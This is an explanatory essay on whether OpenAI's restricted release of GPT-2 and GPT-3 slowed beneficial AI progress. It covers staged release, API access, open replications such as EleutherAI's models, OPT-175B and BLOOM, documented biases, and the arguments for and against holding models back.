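# Does Restricting Early Language Models Such as GPT-3 Slow Beneficial AI Progress?

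## What GPT-3 was and how access to it was restricted

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. The AI company OpenAI described it in a research paper in May 2020, when it was ten times as large as any earlier model of its kind. OpenAI did not publish the model. From June 2020, outsiders could send text to GPT-3 over the internet and get its continuation back, but until November 2021 they needed OpenAI's approval to do so.

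Critics of this arrangement argued that early models were a step towards better ones, so keeping researchers away from them would delay the benefits of later AI. Defenders answered that wide release was premature, or that slower progress is safer. Which side is right depends largely on what kind of system GPT-3 was, what exactly OpenAI withheld, and for how long.

### How GPT-3 worked

A language model estimates which words are likely to come next. After "the cat sat on the", it should rate "mat" as much more likely than "carburettor". It writes by picking a likely continuation, adding it to the text and repeating the step.

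The model acquires this ability in pretraining, the training that comes before any particular use. It predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with what the author wrote, and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the prediction would have been slightly better. After enough adjustments, the parameters encode a good deal of grammar, fact and writing habits. Their learned values are called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, study how it works internally and modify it, but others need the owner's permission to use it.

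*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which are fragments of text that average about 0.7 of a word. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which they filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from books, Wikipedia and another collection of web pages.

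The paper became famous for how it used the model as well as for the model's size. Until then, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model for a specific task by training it further on thousands of worked examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands, which changed its weights. Brown and colleagues tested whether a large enough model could do without this step. They put the task in the prompt, the text that the user supplies, and left the weights unchanged. A "few-shot" prompt contains several worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unfinished case for the model to complete. A "one-shot" prompt contains one example, and a "zero-shot" prompt contains an instruction but no examples. For example, a user might write an instruction to translate English into French, give "sea otter" with its translation, "loutre de mer", and end with "cheese". The model should then add "fromage".

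The method worked on a surprising range of tasks. After a short demonstration, GPT-3 corrected "The patient was died" to "The patient died", but it also dropped the word "cheap" from a request to rent a house cheap, which changed the meaning. When told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, the model wrote a sentence in which people "screeghed at each other". With examples in the prompt, it scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, beating models that were fine-tuned for the task and also not allowed to look up answers. On Natural Questions, another question set, it scored 29.9%, while the best of those fine-tuned models scored 36.6%.

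Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that examples in the prompt helped large models more than small ones. GPT-3's design was nearly the same as GPT-2's. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin et al., 2021) reports on a discussion among researchers who found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more data. Several of them expected still larger models to go further. For the argument about stepping stones, this trend matters more than any single score, because it made GPT-3 useful as evidence about what to build next as well as a tool.

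### A research result more than a product

OpenAI was not selling anything in May 2020. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, traces the later commercial service to an internal tool from about January 2020. Staff had noticed that the more their colleagues played with the big models, the more they discovered about them. OpenAI had the idea of charging for access only afterwards.

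The GPT-3 paper lists many faults that a product team would have wanted to fix. The model repeated and contradicted itself over longer passages, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. It did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another. It was also expensive and inconvenient to run. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from a prompt or only recognised tasks it had met in training. A bug had left some of the test questions in the training text. They reported that retraining was not feasible because of the cost, so they measured the effect on the results instead and found it small on most tests.

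OpenAI wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had first viewed GPT-3 as "an internal research artifact rather than a production system", and so had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have.

Yet some of GPT-3's output was already good enough to cause worry. Brown and colleagues showed short news articles to about 80 Americans for each model they tested, and asked whether a person or a model had written each one. Participants identified GPT-3's articles 52% of the time, compared with 86% for a deliberately bad model and the 50% expected from guessing.

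The phrase "research artifact" can be used to argue for or against restricting GPT-3. Shevlane describes a custom among AI researchers of sharing the models they write about so that others can check the results and build on them. By that custom, OpenAI should have shared a research artifact. But the phrase also describes something unfinished, poorly understood and trained on lightly cleaned text.

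An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that GPT-3 "existed for a long time before the paper came out" and that the company had delayed publishing the paper by some months, partly out of concern about artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human abilities). The employee doubted that a delay of months mattered much. The team also set out to write "a really big, dull paper", and OpenAI published no blog post with it.

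### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had held a model back once before, by a different method. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of four sizes, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the larger models' weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cites the risk that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. Critics of restriction could quote its concession that, because the techniques behind such systems are central to AI research, nobody could control research of this kind without "slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". However, that concession concerns control over a whole line of research, and withholding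 one set of weights is a much milder measure.

The choice was unusual at the time. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) noted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that AI researchers are normally very open about sharing trained models, and that the reaction from academics who work on language had been mostly hostile.

In May 2019 OpenAI settled on what it called staged release, which meant publishing a family of models one size at a time and looking for harm between releases. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. Four research institutions, among them Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, got early access to larger models to study misuse, bias and detection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's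 own account of the episode, mentions extensive negotiation over the legal agreements for this access.

Meanwhile, other people were building their own copies of the model. One was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never used this type of model before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the work took around 200 hours and €600 to €800 of personal spending. A Google research programme supplied the heavy computing for free. Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July 2019 unless someone gave a convincing reason not to, but dropped the plan after talking to other researchers. In the *Addendum*, Leahy conceded that the copy differed from OpenAI's model and that the evaluation contained "several rookie mistakes".

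In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, worked with colleagues to release the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* values the computing at about $50,000. Neither student had worked on language models before. The team adapted code from Grover, a similar model by academic researchers in Seattle, and reported that their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most test sets. Because OpenAI had kept its training data, they also assembled an open substitute, OpenWebText. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading the dataset close to 500,000 times a month.

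By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, since such models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for work so easy to copy, but possibly valuable as a precedent.

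OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, with code and weights, in November 2019. Readers in a Cornell survey had rated its text's credibility at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues added that secrecy was no longer workable because motivated people could reproduce the results. OpenAI had held back its largest model for nine months, but the public had gone without a model of that size for only about six, because the Brown students had released their own.

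### From the GPT-3 paper to open sign-up

GPT-3 was much harder to copy than GPT-2. Shevlane attributes the weakness of the GPT-2 experiment to familiar methods and affordable computing, which allowed too many groups to rebuild the model. GPT-3's methods were no less familiar, and Brown and colleagues published the number of layers, the learning rates and the mix of training data. But training GPT-3 took roughly 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, more than 100 times the 2.5 × 10²¹ used for GPT-2. A student with borrowed hardware could no longer copy the model, although better-funded groups later did.

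On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened a private beta, a trial for selected users, of the OpenAI API. An API, or application programming interface, lets one piece of software send requests to another. A customer's program sent a prompt to OpenAI's computers and received the continuation, but the model's weights stayed on those computers. Early users included the companies Algolia, Quizlet and Reddit. Before releasing an application to the public, developers had to pass a review in which OpenAI asked how open-ended the application was, who would use it and how they planned to deal with misuse. Academics could also apply for access, but very few received it at first.

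OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API and not the model itself:

- **Revenue.** Selling access would help to pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- **The cost of running the model.** Large models take expertise to deploy and are very expensive to run, so that few besides larger companies could have benefited from the weights. An API would bring in smaller businesses and organisations.
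- **Response to misuse.** OpenAI could cut off a harmful user of the API, whereas it could never take back weights that people had downloaded. Since nobody could predict all the uses, it "feels inherently safer to release them via an API" and to broaden access over time.

The cost of running GPT-3 is a good reason to offer an API, but it does not explain why OpenAI did not also publish the weights for the universities and companies able to use them. When OpenAI (2024) explained its history to a US government agency that was considering policy on open models, it quoted the passages about its other two reasons, revenue and preventing misuse, and left out the one about cost. Both were reasons to withhold the weights, so an observer cannot tell from the decision alone how much each one mattered.

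The commercial side of GPT-3 became clearer on 22 September 2020, when Microsoft announced a licence to the model. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before and had built the supercomputer that trained GPT-3. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive and discussed using GPT-3 in its own products and services. OpenAI (2020) said the deal would not affect access through the API, for which it had already received tens of thousands of applications. Both statements can be true, but OpenAI had declined to publish the model partly on safety grounds and had now licensed it to one of the world's largest software firms.

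GPT-3 became well known even though access was restricted. Shevlane found that public interest stayed low after the paper and jumped in the third week of July 2020, when people in the beta began posting what the model had written for them. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) that by March 2021, with the waitlist still in place, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and it was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day.

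OpenAI ended the waitlist on 18 November 2021, a little over seventeen months after the beta began. Developers in the countries it supported could then sign up and start using GPT-3 immediately. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress on safeguards, such as a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. The company still reviewed applications built on GPT-3 before they went live and banned, among other things, spam, adult content and text meant to influence politics. It never released GPT-3's weights.

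### Degrees of release

The terms "open" and "closed" leave out most of this history. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from systems that outsiders cannot reach to systems whose every component they can download. The ladder below adapts that scheme. It distinguishes models about which nothing has been published from those described in a paper, and APIs that require approval from those anyone can join. It omits staged release, which Solaiman counts as a level, because a staged release is a way of moving up the ladder over time.

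| Rung | What outsiders get | GPT-2 (full size) and GPT-3 | Another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No word that the model exists | GPT-3 until May 2020 | |
| Paper only | A description, test scores, sample texts | GPT-2 from February 2019, apart from a few research partners; GPT-3 in the weeks before 11 June 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Approved API | Prompts and replies, with permission | GPT-3, June 2020 to November 2021 | |
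| Open API | Prompts and replies for anyone who signs up and keeps the rules | GPT-3 from November 2021 | |
| Weights | A copy to run, study and alter | GPT-2 from November 2019 | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Weights with code and data | Everything needed to check the model or rebuild it | Neither | GPT-J, from the research collective EleutherAI |

GPT-2 was one level short of fully open because OpenAI published only a sample of its training text. GPT-3 was two levels short, and the largest gap between levels is the one between an open API and the weights. A person with API access can observe what the model does, while a person with the weights can also investigate why it does it, retrain it, or remove its safeguards. According to Solaiman, each step towards openness makes outside audits and research easier but misuse harder to control. A developer can also close an API later, but cannot recall weights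 that people have downloaded. Leaks can also make a model more open than its developer intended. In 2022, someone leaked the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion twelve days into a planned gradual release.

### Two questions

To say that restricting GPT-3 slowed beneficial progress is to make two claims, and a person can accept either without the other.

One claim, about cause and effect, is that the field would be further along by now if more people had held the weights, or had them sooner. "Further along" could mean stronger models, the aim of capability research. It could also mean better tests and explanations of existing models, or ways to make them safer, which can be called understanding research. Offering access through an API might hamper one kind of research and hardly affect the other.

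The other claim is that the lost progress would have left people better off over decades, counting safety as well as ability. Someone who thinks that restriction slows AI, and that AI is moving too fast, will see the delay as a benefit. Leahy, the student who rebuilt GPT-2, came to hold a similar view. By the time of the interview with Shevlane, Leahy was a full-time researcher on large models and thought OpenAI had already given away too much with GPT-3, even though access was through an API. Before GPT-3 appeared, most researchers had thought that just making models bigger was silly, and in Leahy's opinion that prejudice had been "a great thing to slow down capabilities".

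## The case that restriction delays progress

In July 2020, a month after OpenAI opened its private beta, Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who wanted to build a version of GPT-3 that anyone could download. This was an odd project for someone who later said that OpenAI had given away too much, but critics of restriction objected for different reasons. Some thought it slowed AI as a whole. EleutherAI thought it badly slowed the people trying to understand stronger models, with little effect on the companies building them.

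### Six claims

The full argument that restricting early models delays beneficial AI combines six claims. A person can dislike restriction without holding all of them, but the conclusion needs every one:

1. Developers build later, better systems on what people learned from earlier ones.
2. People outside the company that made a model do a good part of that learning.
3. Restricting the model stops them from doing it.
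4. Nothing else makes up for the lost work, whether from the company's own staff or from other models.
5. The delay lasts, so that systems built years later also arrive late.
6. It would be good to have those systems sooner.

The first five claims are empirical. Evidence could in principle settle them, but the available evidence is indirect because nobody can observe what would have happened if GPT-3's weights had been made public in 2020. The sixth is a value judgement. It depends partly on forecasts of what later AI will do, and partly on how a person weighs benefits to people alive now against risks to everyone who might live later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same division for openness in AI generally in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*.

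### What outsiders contribute

Later systems build on earlier ones. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happened with language models. Researchers saw that GPT-2 could do tasks nobody had trained it for, and that larger versions did them better. This prompted others to measure the effect of size and to build much larger models, including GPT-3. A small model can't always substitute for a large one, because many of the most interesting abilities appear only above a certain size, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022).

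How much outsiders contribute is more open to dispute. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, called open-source researchers the "core innovation engine" of AI. Her examples were the algorithms behind ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion and several methods for training models more cheaply. But she used "open source" broadly, since the Transformer, the design that ChatGPT and GPT-3 share, came from researchers at Google, who published it in 2017. The Transformer is a good argument for publishing methods, but OpenAI did publish most of GPT-3's.

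EleutherAI's own dataset, the Pile, is better evidence. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes the group's early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They put together about 800 gigabytes of text for training language models. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) lists parts of the Pile among the training text for OPT-175B, Meta's copy of GPT-3. The developers of Jurassic-1, another commercial model of about that size, told EleutherAI that they had also trained on the Pile. Outsiders can clearly help to build large models, even when they start with little standing in the field. But EleutherAI's volunteers made the Pile without GPT-3's weights, and the argument that restriction delays progress depends on how much of outsiders' work requires having the model.

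### What GPT-3's users could not study

*In the Name of Openness* (Giansiracusa, 2022) described GPT-3 as "application open but research closed". By then anyone could pay to use it, but only OpenAI and Microsoft had the weights.

Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J, one of EleutherAI's open models, did better on arithmetic problems that appeared more often in its training text, which suggests that it was partly recalling answers rather than working them out. Black and colleagues saw no reason why GPT-3 should be different, but they could not check because OpenAI had not released its training data.

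When Meta's researchers compared OPT-175B with GPT-3, they reached GPT-3 through OpenAI's API and could not be sure exactly what they were testing. They asked both models whether statements were racist or sexist. With a few examples in the prompt and a yes-or-no answer, OPT-175B scored 0.759 out of 1 and GPT-3 scored 0.354. The researchers could only guess why. OPT-175B's training text included a lot of unmoderated social media, which may have taught it to recognise abuse, but OpenAI might also have added safety controls to the API that the original GPT-3 did not have. The researchers also could not reproduce GPT-3's published scores on a reading comprehension test through the API. With GPT-3's weights, they could at least have been sure which model they were running.

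Money was a separate obstacle. Black and colleagues tested GPT-3 only on prompts without worked examples because they could not afford more. Publishing the weights would not have removed that obstacle, since running a large model is also expensive. GPT-NeoX-20B, the model they released, had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters but still needed two high-end gaming graphics cards or one professional card to run, and far more hardware to retrain. They conceded that truly widespread access to models would require widespread access to computers.

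Biderman's clearest example of a lost benefit is Minerva, a language model for mathematics that was more closed than GPT-3. Google announced it in June 2022 but did not let mathematicians use it. Several academics worked with Google on Baldur, a system for formal reasoning built on top of Minerva, and lost access to the system they had helped create when the project ended. When Biderman told a National Academies workshop that EleutherAI was reproducing Minerva, a dozen academics thanked Biderman afterwards. Their enthusiasm shows that mathematicians wanted such a model, but not how much mathematics they would have done with it. The restriction mainly kept them from using Minerva, since Google could go on improving it without them.

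### Why EleutherAI released its models

In 2021 EleutherAI published its reasons for building an open model like GPT-3. The group thought the first AI able to transform society might be a scaled-up version of existing language models, with no radically new ideas. If so, studying GPT-3 could teach people something about later, dangerous systems. The group also thought such research was safe, because GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed. It saw a chance to do safety research on large models before they became dangerous, and argued that some of the most useful work, especially on interpretability, required access to the model itself.

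Black and colleagues were more specific about this research the following year. They hoped researchers would work out the steps by which a model arrives at its output, and so catch deceptive behaviour before it caused harm. They also suggested using what language models learn about human values to help train other AI systems, and getting models to write out their reasoning in readable form. To help researchers see how abilities develop, they released copies of GPT-NeoX-20B saved every 1,000 steps of its 150,000-step training run, which a commercial API to a finished model does not provide. They added that open models had already made several studies possible, including some on how models memorise passages of their training text.

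EleutherAI's next reason is harder to reconcile with the view that restriction slows AI as a whole. It estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done "the moment the paper was published". The figure is rhetorical, but the reasoning is clear. The paper showed that a simple, familiar design kept improving as it grew, and any organisation with enough money could act on that. As evidence, the post lists six other large models, from Nvidia's Megatron-LM to China's Wudao 2.0, and cites OpenAI's estimate that it was at best about six months ahead of its imitators.

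If that is right, withholding GPT-3's weights did almost nothing to slow the companies building stronger models. Black and colleagues made the same argument about releasing GPT-NeoX-20B. They said the most aggressive developers already had better models and would gain little from it, while researchers with less money would gain a great deal. Once everyone knew that bigger models worked, the weights were mainly useful to people who could not afford to train their own, which also explains how Leahy could regret the GPT-3 paper and still help build an open copy.

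EleutherAI also objected to relying on secrecy for security. If language models can flood public debate with convincing rubbish, it argued, people need to study the attacks and develop defences, and hiding the models only delays that work. It compared language models to Photoshop, noting that nobody had responded to doctored images by banning the software or the study of such images. It also suspected the companies' motives, since putting a model behind a paid API costs them little and lets them say they have contributed to safety. Black and colleagues pointed out that the people who wanted to keep large models from the public did not propose to give them up themselves.

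### Meta, BigScience and the cost of copying

Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper. In the accompanying paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that restricted access had limited research into how and why large models work, "hindering progress" on known problems such as bias and toxic output. They wanted the whole research community to decide what counts as harm, and it needed models to study to do that.

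Meta disagreed with OpenAI about what researchers should have, but it was nearly as cautious about the general public. It let anyone download versions with up to 66 billion parameters and gave the full model only to researchers who asked for it, under a licence that banned commercial use. Zhang and colleagues considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment". Meta (2022) reported that by late July it had received more than 4,500 requests and, after screening each by hand, granted access to 668 organisations and other applicants in 49 countries, including about 300 universities. Applicants proposed to work on protein design, quantum physics, translation between languages with little written material, and bias in survey interviews. These proposals are not evidence of results, but the requests show that many people wanted a model of this kind for research two years after OpenAI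 had built one.

BigScience, a collaboration that began with the AI company Hugging Face and French language researchers, released BLOOM in July 2022. The model had 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. More than 1,200 people registered for the project, several hundred contributed directly, and a French public grant paid for the computing. Le Scao and colleagues wrote that most researchers had no part in developing large language models, either because they could not afford to train one or because the companies that could kept their models private. They argued that, as a result, most large models were trained mainly on English text. BLOOM's training text covered 46 human languages.

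Releasing GPT-3's weights would have solved only part of this problem. Researchers could have retrained the model on other languages, but they could not have influenced OpenAI's original choice of training data. BigScience wanted to help build models as well as use them, and a supercomputer grant was more useful for building them than a copy of another developer's weights.

These projects did make up for restricted access, but only after two years and a great deal of work. EleutherAI hoped to have a model like GPT-3 by August 2021, but the largest it produced was GPT-NeoX-20B, in 2022. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips and had to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. Zhang and colleagues estimated that training emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide, or about twice that with tests and downtime, and warned that repeated attempts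 to copy such models would add to the total. A critic of restriction can count all this as part of the loss, because these people could have been studying GPT-3 instead of rebuilding it.

Copying did produce some useful knowledge, though. Meta published its training logbook, which included the crashes and improvised repairs that research papers usually leave out. Researchers can also use a second model to find mistakes they made by studying only one. Earlier researchers had concluded from GPT-3 that worked examples in the prompt did not help on a broad test of academic knowledge. When Black and colleagues tried the same test on GPT-NeoX-20B and on a family of models from Meta, examples helped considerably. The earlier conclusion was true of GPT-3 but not of language models in general, which nobody could have discovered from GPT-3's weights alone.

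### How long a delay?

A calculation with made-up numbers shows what the size of the delay depends on. Suppose that outsiders normally supply a share *s* of the field's progress, and that a restriction shuts them out completely for 18 months, roughly as long as OpenAI required approval to use GPT-3. Insiders carry on at their usual pace. Each month, the field then makes only 1 − *s* of a normal month's progress, and by the end it has fallen behind by

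18 × *s* months.

If outsiders supply a fifth of progress, so that *s* = 0.2, the loss is 3.6 months. The pace returns to normal when the outsiders come back, but later advances still arrive 3.6 months late unless they catch up. They may well recover some of those months, since they can read what insiders have published in the meantime and skip the dead ends.

In practice, few outsiders had to stop work completely, because they had GPT-2, smaller open models and, in some cases, the API. The table shows how much difference these alternatives make, before any catching up.

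| Outsiders' share of progress (*s*) | Delay if all their work stops | Delay if half their work stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 months | 0.45 months |
| 0.2 | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 0.5 | 9 months | 4.5 months |

None of these figures is an estimate of what happened. Someone who thinks only the weights matter should also use a longer period, since researchers waited about 24 months for a downloadable model of GPT-3's size. With *s* at 0.2, that gives 4.8 months.

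The formula assumes that more ideas always mean faster progress. But if only the developer's own computing power limits when the next model arrives, restriction causes no delay, however good outsiders' ideas are. Leahy took roughly this view of the race to build larger models, telling VentureBeat in 2021 that "whoever has the biggest computer will make the biggest model". EleutherAI had free use of Google's specialised chips, but calculated that training a model like GPT-3 on them would take more than two years.

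However, better methods can ease a shortage of hardware. An OpenAI survey cited by VentureBeat found that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a standard image-recognition test had halved every 16 months since 2012. If outsiders find many of these savings, they can speed up even a developer that is short of chips. But they may not need the weights of a finished model to find them. EleutherAI, for example, took one of its improvements, a better way of representing word order, from a 2021 paper by Su and colleagues.

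Restriction may also speed up the developer's own work by bringing in money. Bostrom describes an old concern among economists that a firm has less reason to fund new ideas if it cannot profit from them. OpenAI said it would use revenue from the API to fund research, so restricting GPT-3 could have helped OpenAI's research even if it slowed everyone else's. Bostrom thought it plausible that a lab that was more open would speed up progress on balance, but he expected the effect on AI's overall pace to be modest at most. He was writing about published code and ideas, before GPT-3 existed.

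The dispute depends on how large *s* is and what is holding up the next model. The critics give different answers. Biderman's "core innovation engine" implies a large share for outsiders across the whole field. Black and colleagues, including Biderman, expected an open model to add little to capability research but to matter much more for ethics and safety, because the companies with the largest models employed far fewer people on those subjects than on making models stronger.

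This difference matters more than the average. EleutherAI's complaint can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose that outsiders supply 5% of progress in capability research and 50% in understanding research. By the same formula, an 18-month restriction delays capability research by less than a month and understanding research by nine months. The companies reach their next model almost on schedule, but understanding of that model is then about eight months behind where it would have been without the restriction.

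### Where a stepping stone leads

The first five claims count against restriction only if it would be good to have later systems sooner. If models like GPT-3 lead to far more powerful systems that nobody knows how to control, the same five claims make a good case for restriction.

Critics of restriction can argue that release speeds up safety work more than other AI research, even if they don't claim that faster AI progress is good. Bostrom expected openness in general to have the opposite effect. Safety researchers tend to share their work anyway, so he thought more openness would mostly help the rest of the field and leave the world less time to prepare for advanced AI. EleutherAI would reply that releasing weights is different from sharing ideas, because by 2021 the big developers had their own weights and most safety researchers outside those companies had none.

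That reply applies only to models well behind the leaders, and EleutherAI accepted this limit. It wrote that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (more than 5,000 times as many as GPT-3), because "no one could know what such a system might be capable of". Black and colleagues likewise warned that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances" of their release. But GPT-3 was itself of unprecedented size in May 2020, and EleutherAI was confident that it was safe to study because it had watched the model in use. Its reasons therefore support releasing GPT-3's weights in 2021 much more strongly than releasing them on the first day.

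## The case for holding early models back

People who wanted models such as GPT-3 held back had different reasons. Some worried about the harm a poorly understood model could do immediately. Others thought the early models fairly harmless but wanted researchers to get used to caution before they built something dangerous. Still others feared that an impressive release would start a race to build stronger systems. Defenders of restriction often combined these reasons, although each reason supports a different policy and has different weaknesses.

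### Harm from a poorly understood model

On 18 July 2020, five weeks after OpenAI opened its private beta, Facebook's head of AI, Jerome Pesenti, described GPT-3 as "surprising and creative" but "unsafe due to harmful biases". Pesenti's tweet, which AIhub reproduced, shared examples from Thoughts, an app that used GPT-3 to turn a single word into a short message. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 222* names Satria Technologies as the app's developer. When Pesenti entered the words "Jews", "black", "women" and "holocaust", the app replied with what VentureBeat's *The promise and shortcomings of OpenAI's GPT-3* (2020) called a rash of negative statements. Pesenti wrote that the field needed more progress on responsible AI before anyone put programs that generate language "in production".

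Pesenti was objecting to products, but the criticism also applied to the beta test because Thoughts was already online, and the users OpenAI had approved could show GPT-3's output to everyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had started with a closed beta partly to carry out safety reviews, according to Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* (2020).

Pesenti worked for a competitor, but OpenAI's own researchers had found much the same thing. Axios quoted their warning that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases". In their tests, GPT-3 was more likely to describe women than men by their appearance, and its text about Black people was consistently among the most negative in tone.

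Abubakar Abid, a researcher with access to GPT-3, noticed another bias in August 2020. Abid wrote of being shocked at how hard it was to get the model to write about Muslims without bringing in violence. Switching to Muslim-sounding names barely helped, and the results in French seemed even worse. Chan (2022), in *GPT‑3 and InstructGPT*, describes a study in which Abid and colleagues then measured the effect. They had GPT-3 complete the sentence "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the endings involved violence, such as shooting or killing. Violent endings were much less common when they named another religious group, so the model was reacting to the word "Muslims". Prompts written to counter the stereotype did not easily remove it.

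The study measured what GPT-3 wrote, not whether the writing harmed anyone. But it makes the argument against early deployment concrete. A developer who gets a violent sentence about Muslims can delete it and try again. If the developer misses it, the people it insults are mostly not OpenAI's customers, and they never agreed to help test its model.

OpenAI was still learning how GPT-3 worked. In July 2020, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* reported that it was unclear what was going on inside the model, and quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman calling GPT-3 "just a very early glimpse" of what AI would do. Users could also trust it too much. After a student suggested that GPT-3 had reasoned its way to a correct answer to a medical question, the language researcher Rachael Tatman pleaded with people not to use such models for medical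 advice.

The linguist Emily Bender thought the problems began before deployment, with the training text. In 2020 she told VentureBeat that GPT-3 was "not different in kind" from GPT-2, and that relying on data sets too large for people to check by hand was a fundamental problem. Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues set out the case in a 2021 paper. As Chan summarises it, text from the internet over-represents young people, English speakers and people in developed countries, so a model trained on it disproportionately picks up their prejudices. Even Wikipedia, which was repeated 3.4 times in GPT-3's training, is written mostly by men. Surveys estimate that between 8.8% and 15% of its editors are women or girls. Google forced out Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, over the paper.

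Pesenti's criticism would justify delaying products, or limiting what people may build with a model, until tests show that the model is fit for the purpose. It would not justify withholding the weights from researchers. Pesenti's employer, by then called Meta, later took this position with OPT-175B. Bender's argument would justify not building larger models until someone has examined their training text. Withholding a finished model does not fix that text, and withholding the text as well, as OpenAI did, prevents outsiders from checking it. Critics of restriction can therefore cite Bender against OpenAI.

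Critics of restriction can argue that outsiders have to use a model to find its faults. Abid discovered GPT-3's bias against Muslims by experimenting with the model during the restricted beta. This is a good reason to give researchers early access, but not to put the model into public apps.

A harder problem for Pesenti's side is deciding when the delay should end. In January 2022, twenty months after the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had trained further on about 40 people's ratings of its answers. InstructGPT produced 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, but Chan notes that it produced far more when they asked for toxic text. OpenAI also acknowledged that bias had not improved. A company that had promised to wait until the bias was gone would still have been waiting. Anyone who wants this kind of delay has to accept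 that it may never end or say how much bias is tolerable and in which uses, and Pesenti's tweet did neither.

### Practising on a mild model

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, wrote in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that GPT-2 "probably won't break the internet" but could make it a much worse place. Zelikman worried mainly about astroturfing, or faking widespread public support. Someone had already flooded a US regulator with comments in favour of ending its net neutrality rules, but people noticed because the comments were so alike. GPT-2 could make every comment different at almost no cost.

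Zelikman also expected a copy of GPT-2 to appear online within months, which would end the protection against astroturfing. But Zelikman had another reason to withhold the model. GPT-2 was a "good toy example", and researchers should argue about such cases now to "build up expectations and guidelines for the harder examples". What people learned from the argument would remain useful after a copy appeared. Zelikman would still let some non-profit institutions have the model under contract for specific research.

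A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said the company withheld GPT-2 partly because of possible misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing". Cameron wanted to start changing publication norms while doing so still seemed like "a big joke", because they expected it to be very important in five years. OpenAI kept to its release schedule to the end, even after others had published larger models, and explained in November 2019 that it wanted to give the field a "test case of a full staged release process".

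The same argument led Connor Leahy to decide in June 2019 not to release a copy of GPT-2. After announcing plans to publish it, Leahy spoke to Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, and two of the people who had built GPT-2. Clark described the dangers in more detail than OpenAI had in public, and mentioned Russia's disinformation campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away more worried about misuse but still inclined to release the copy.

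Leahy then talked to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris took nearly the opposite approach. According to Shevlane, he began by saying that releasing the model probably wouldn't do much direct harm. He thought the important thing was for AI researchers to learn to accept delay before far more powerful systems arrived. Leahy agreed at once. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), he wrote that one day "someone will create something truly dangerous", and that researchers needed shared safety norms before then. He argued that if colleagues mocked anyone who took time to check a model, everyone would feel pressure to check less.

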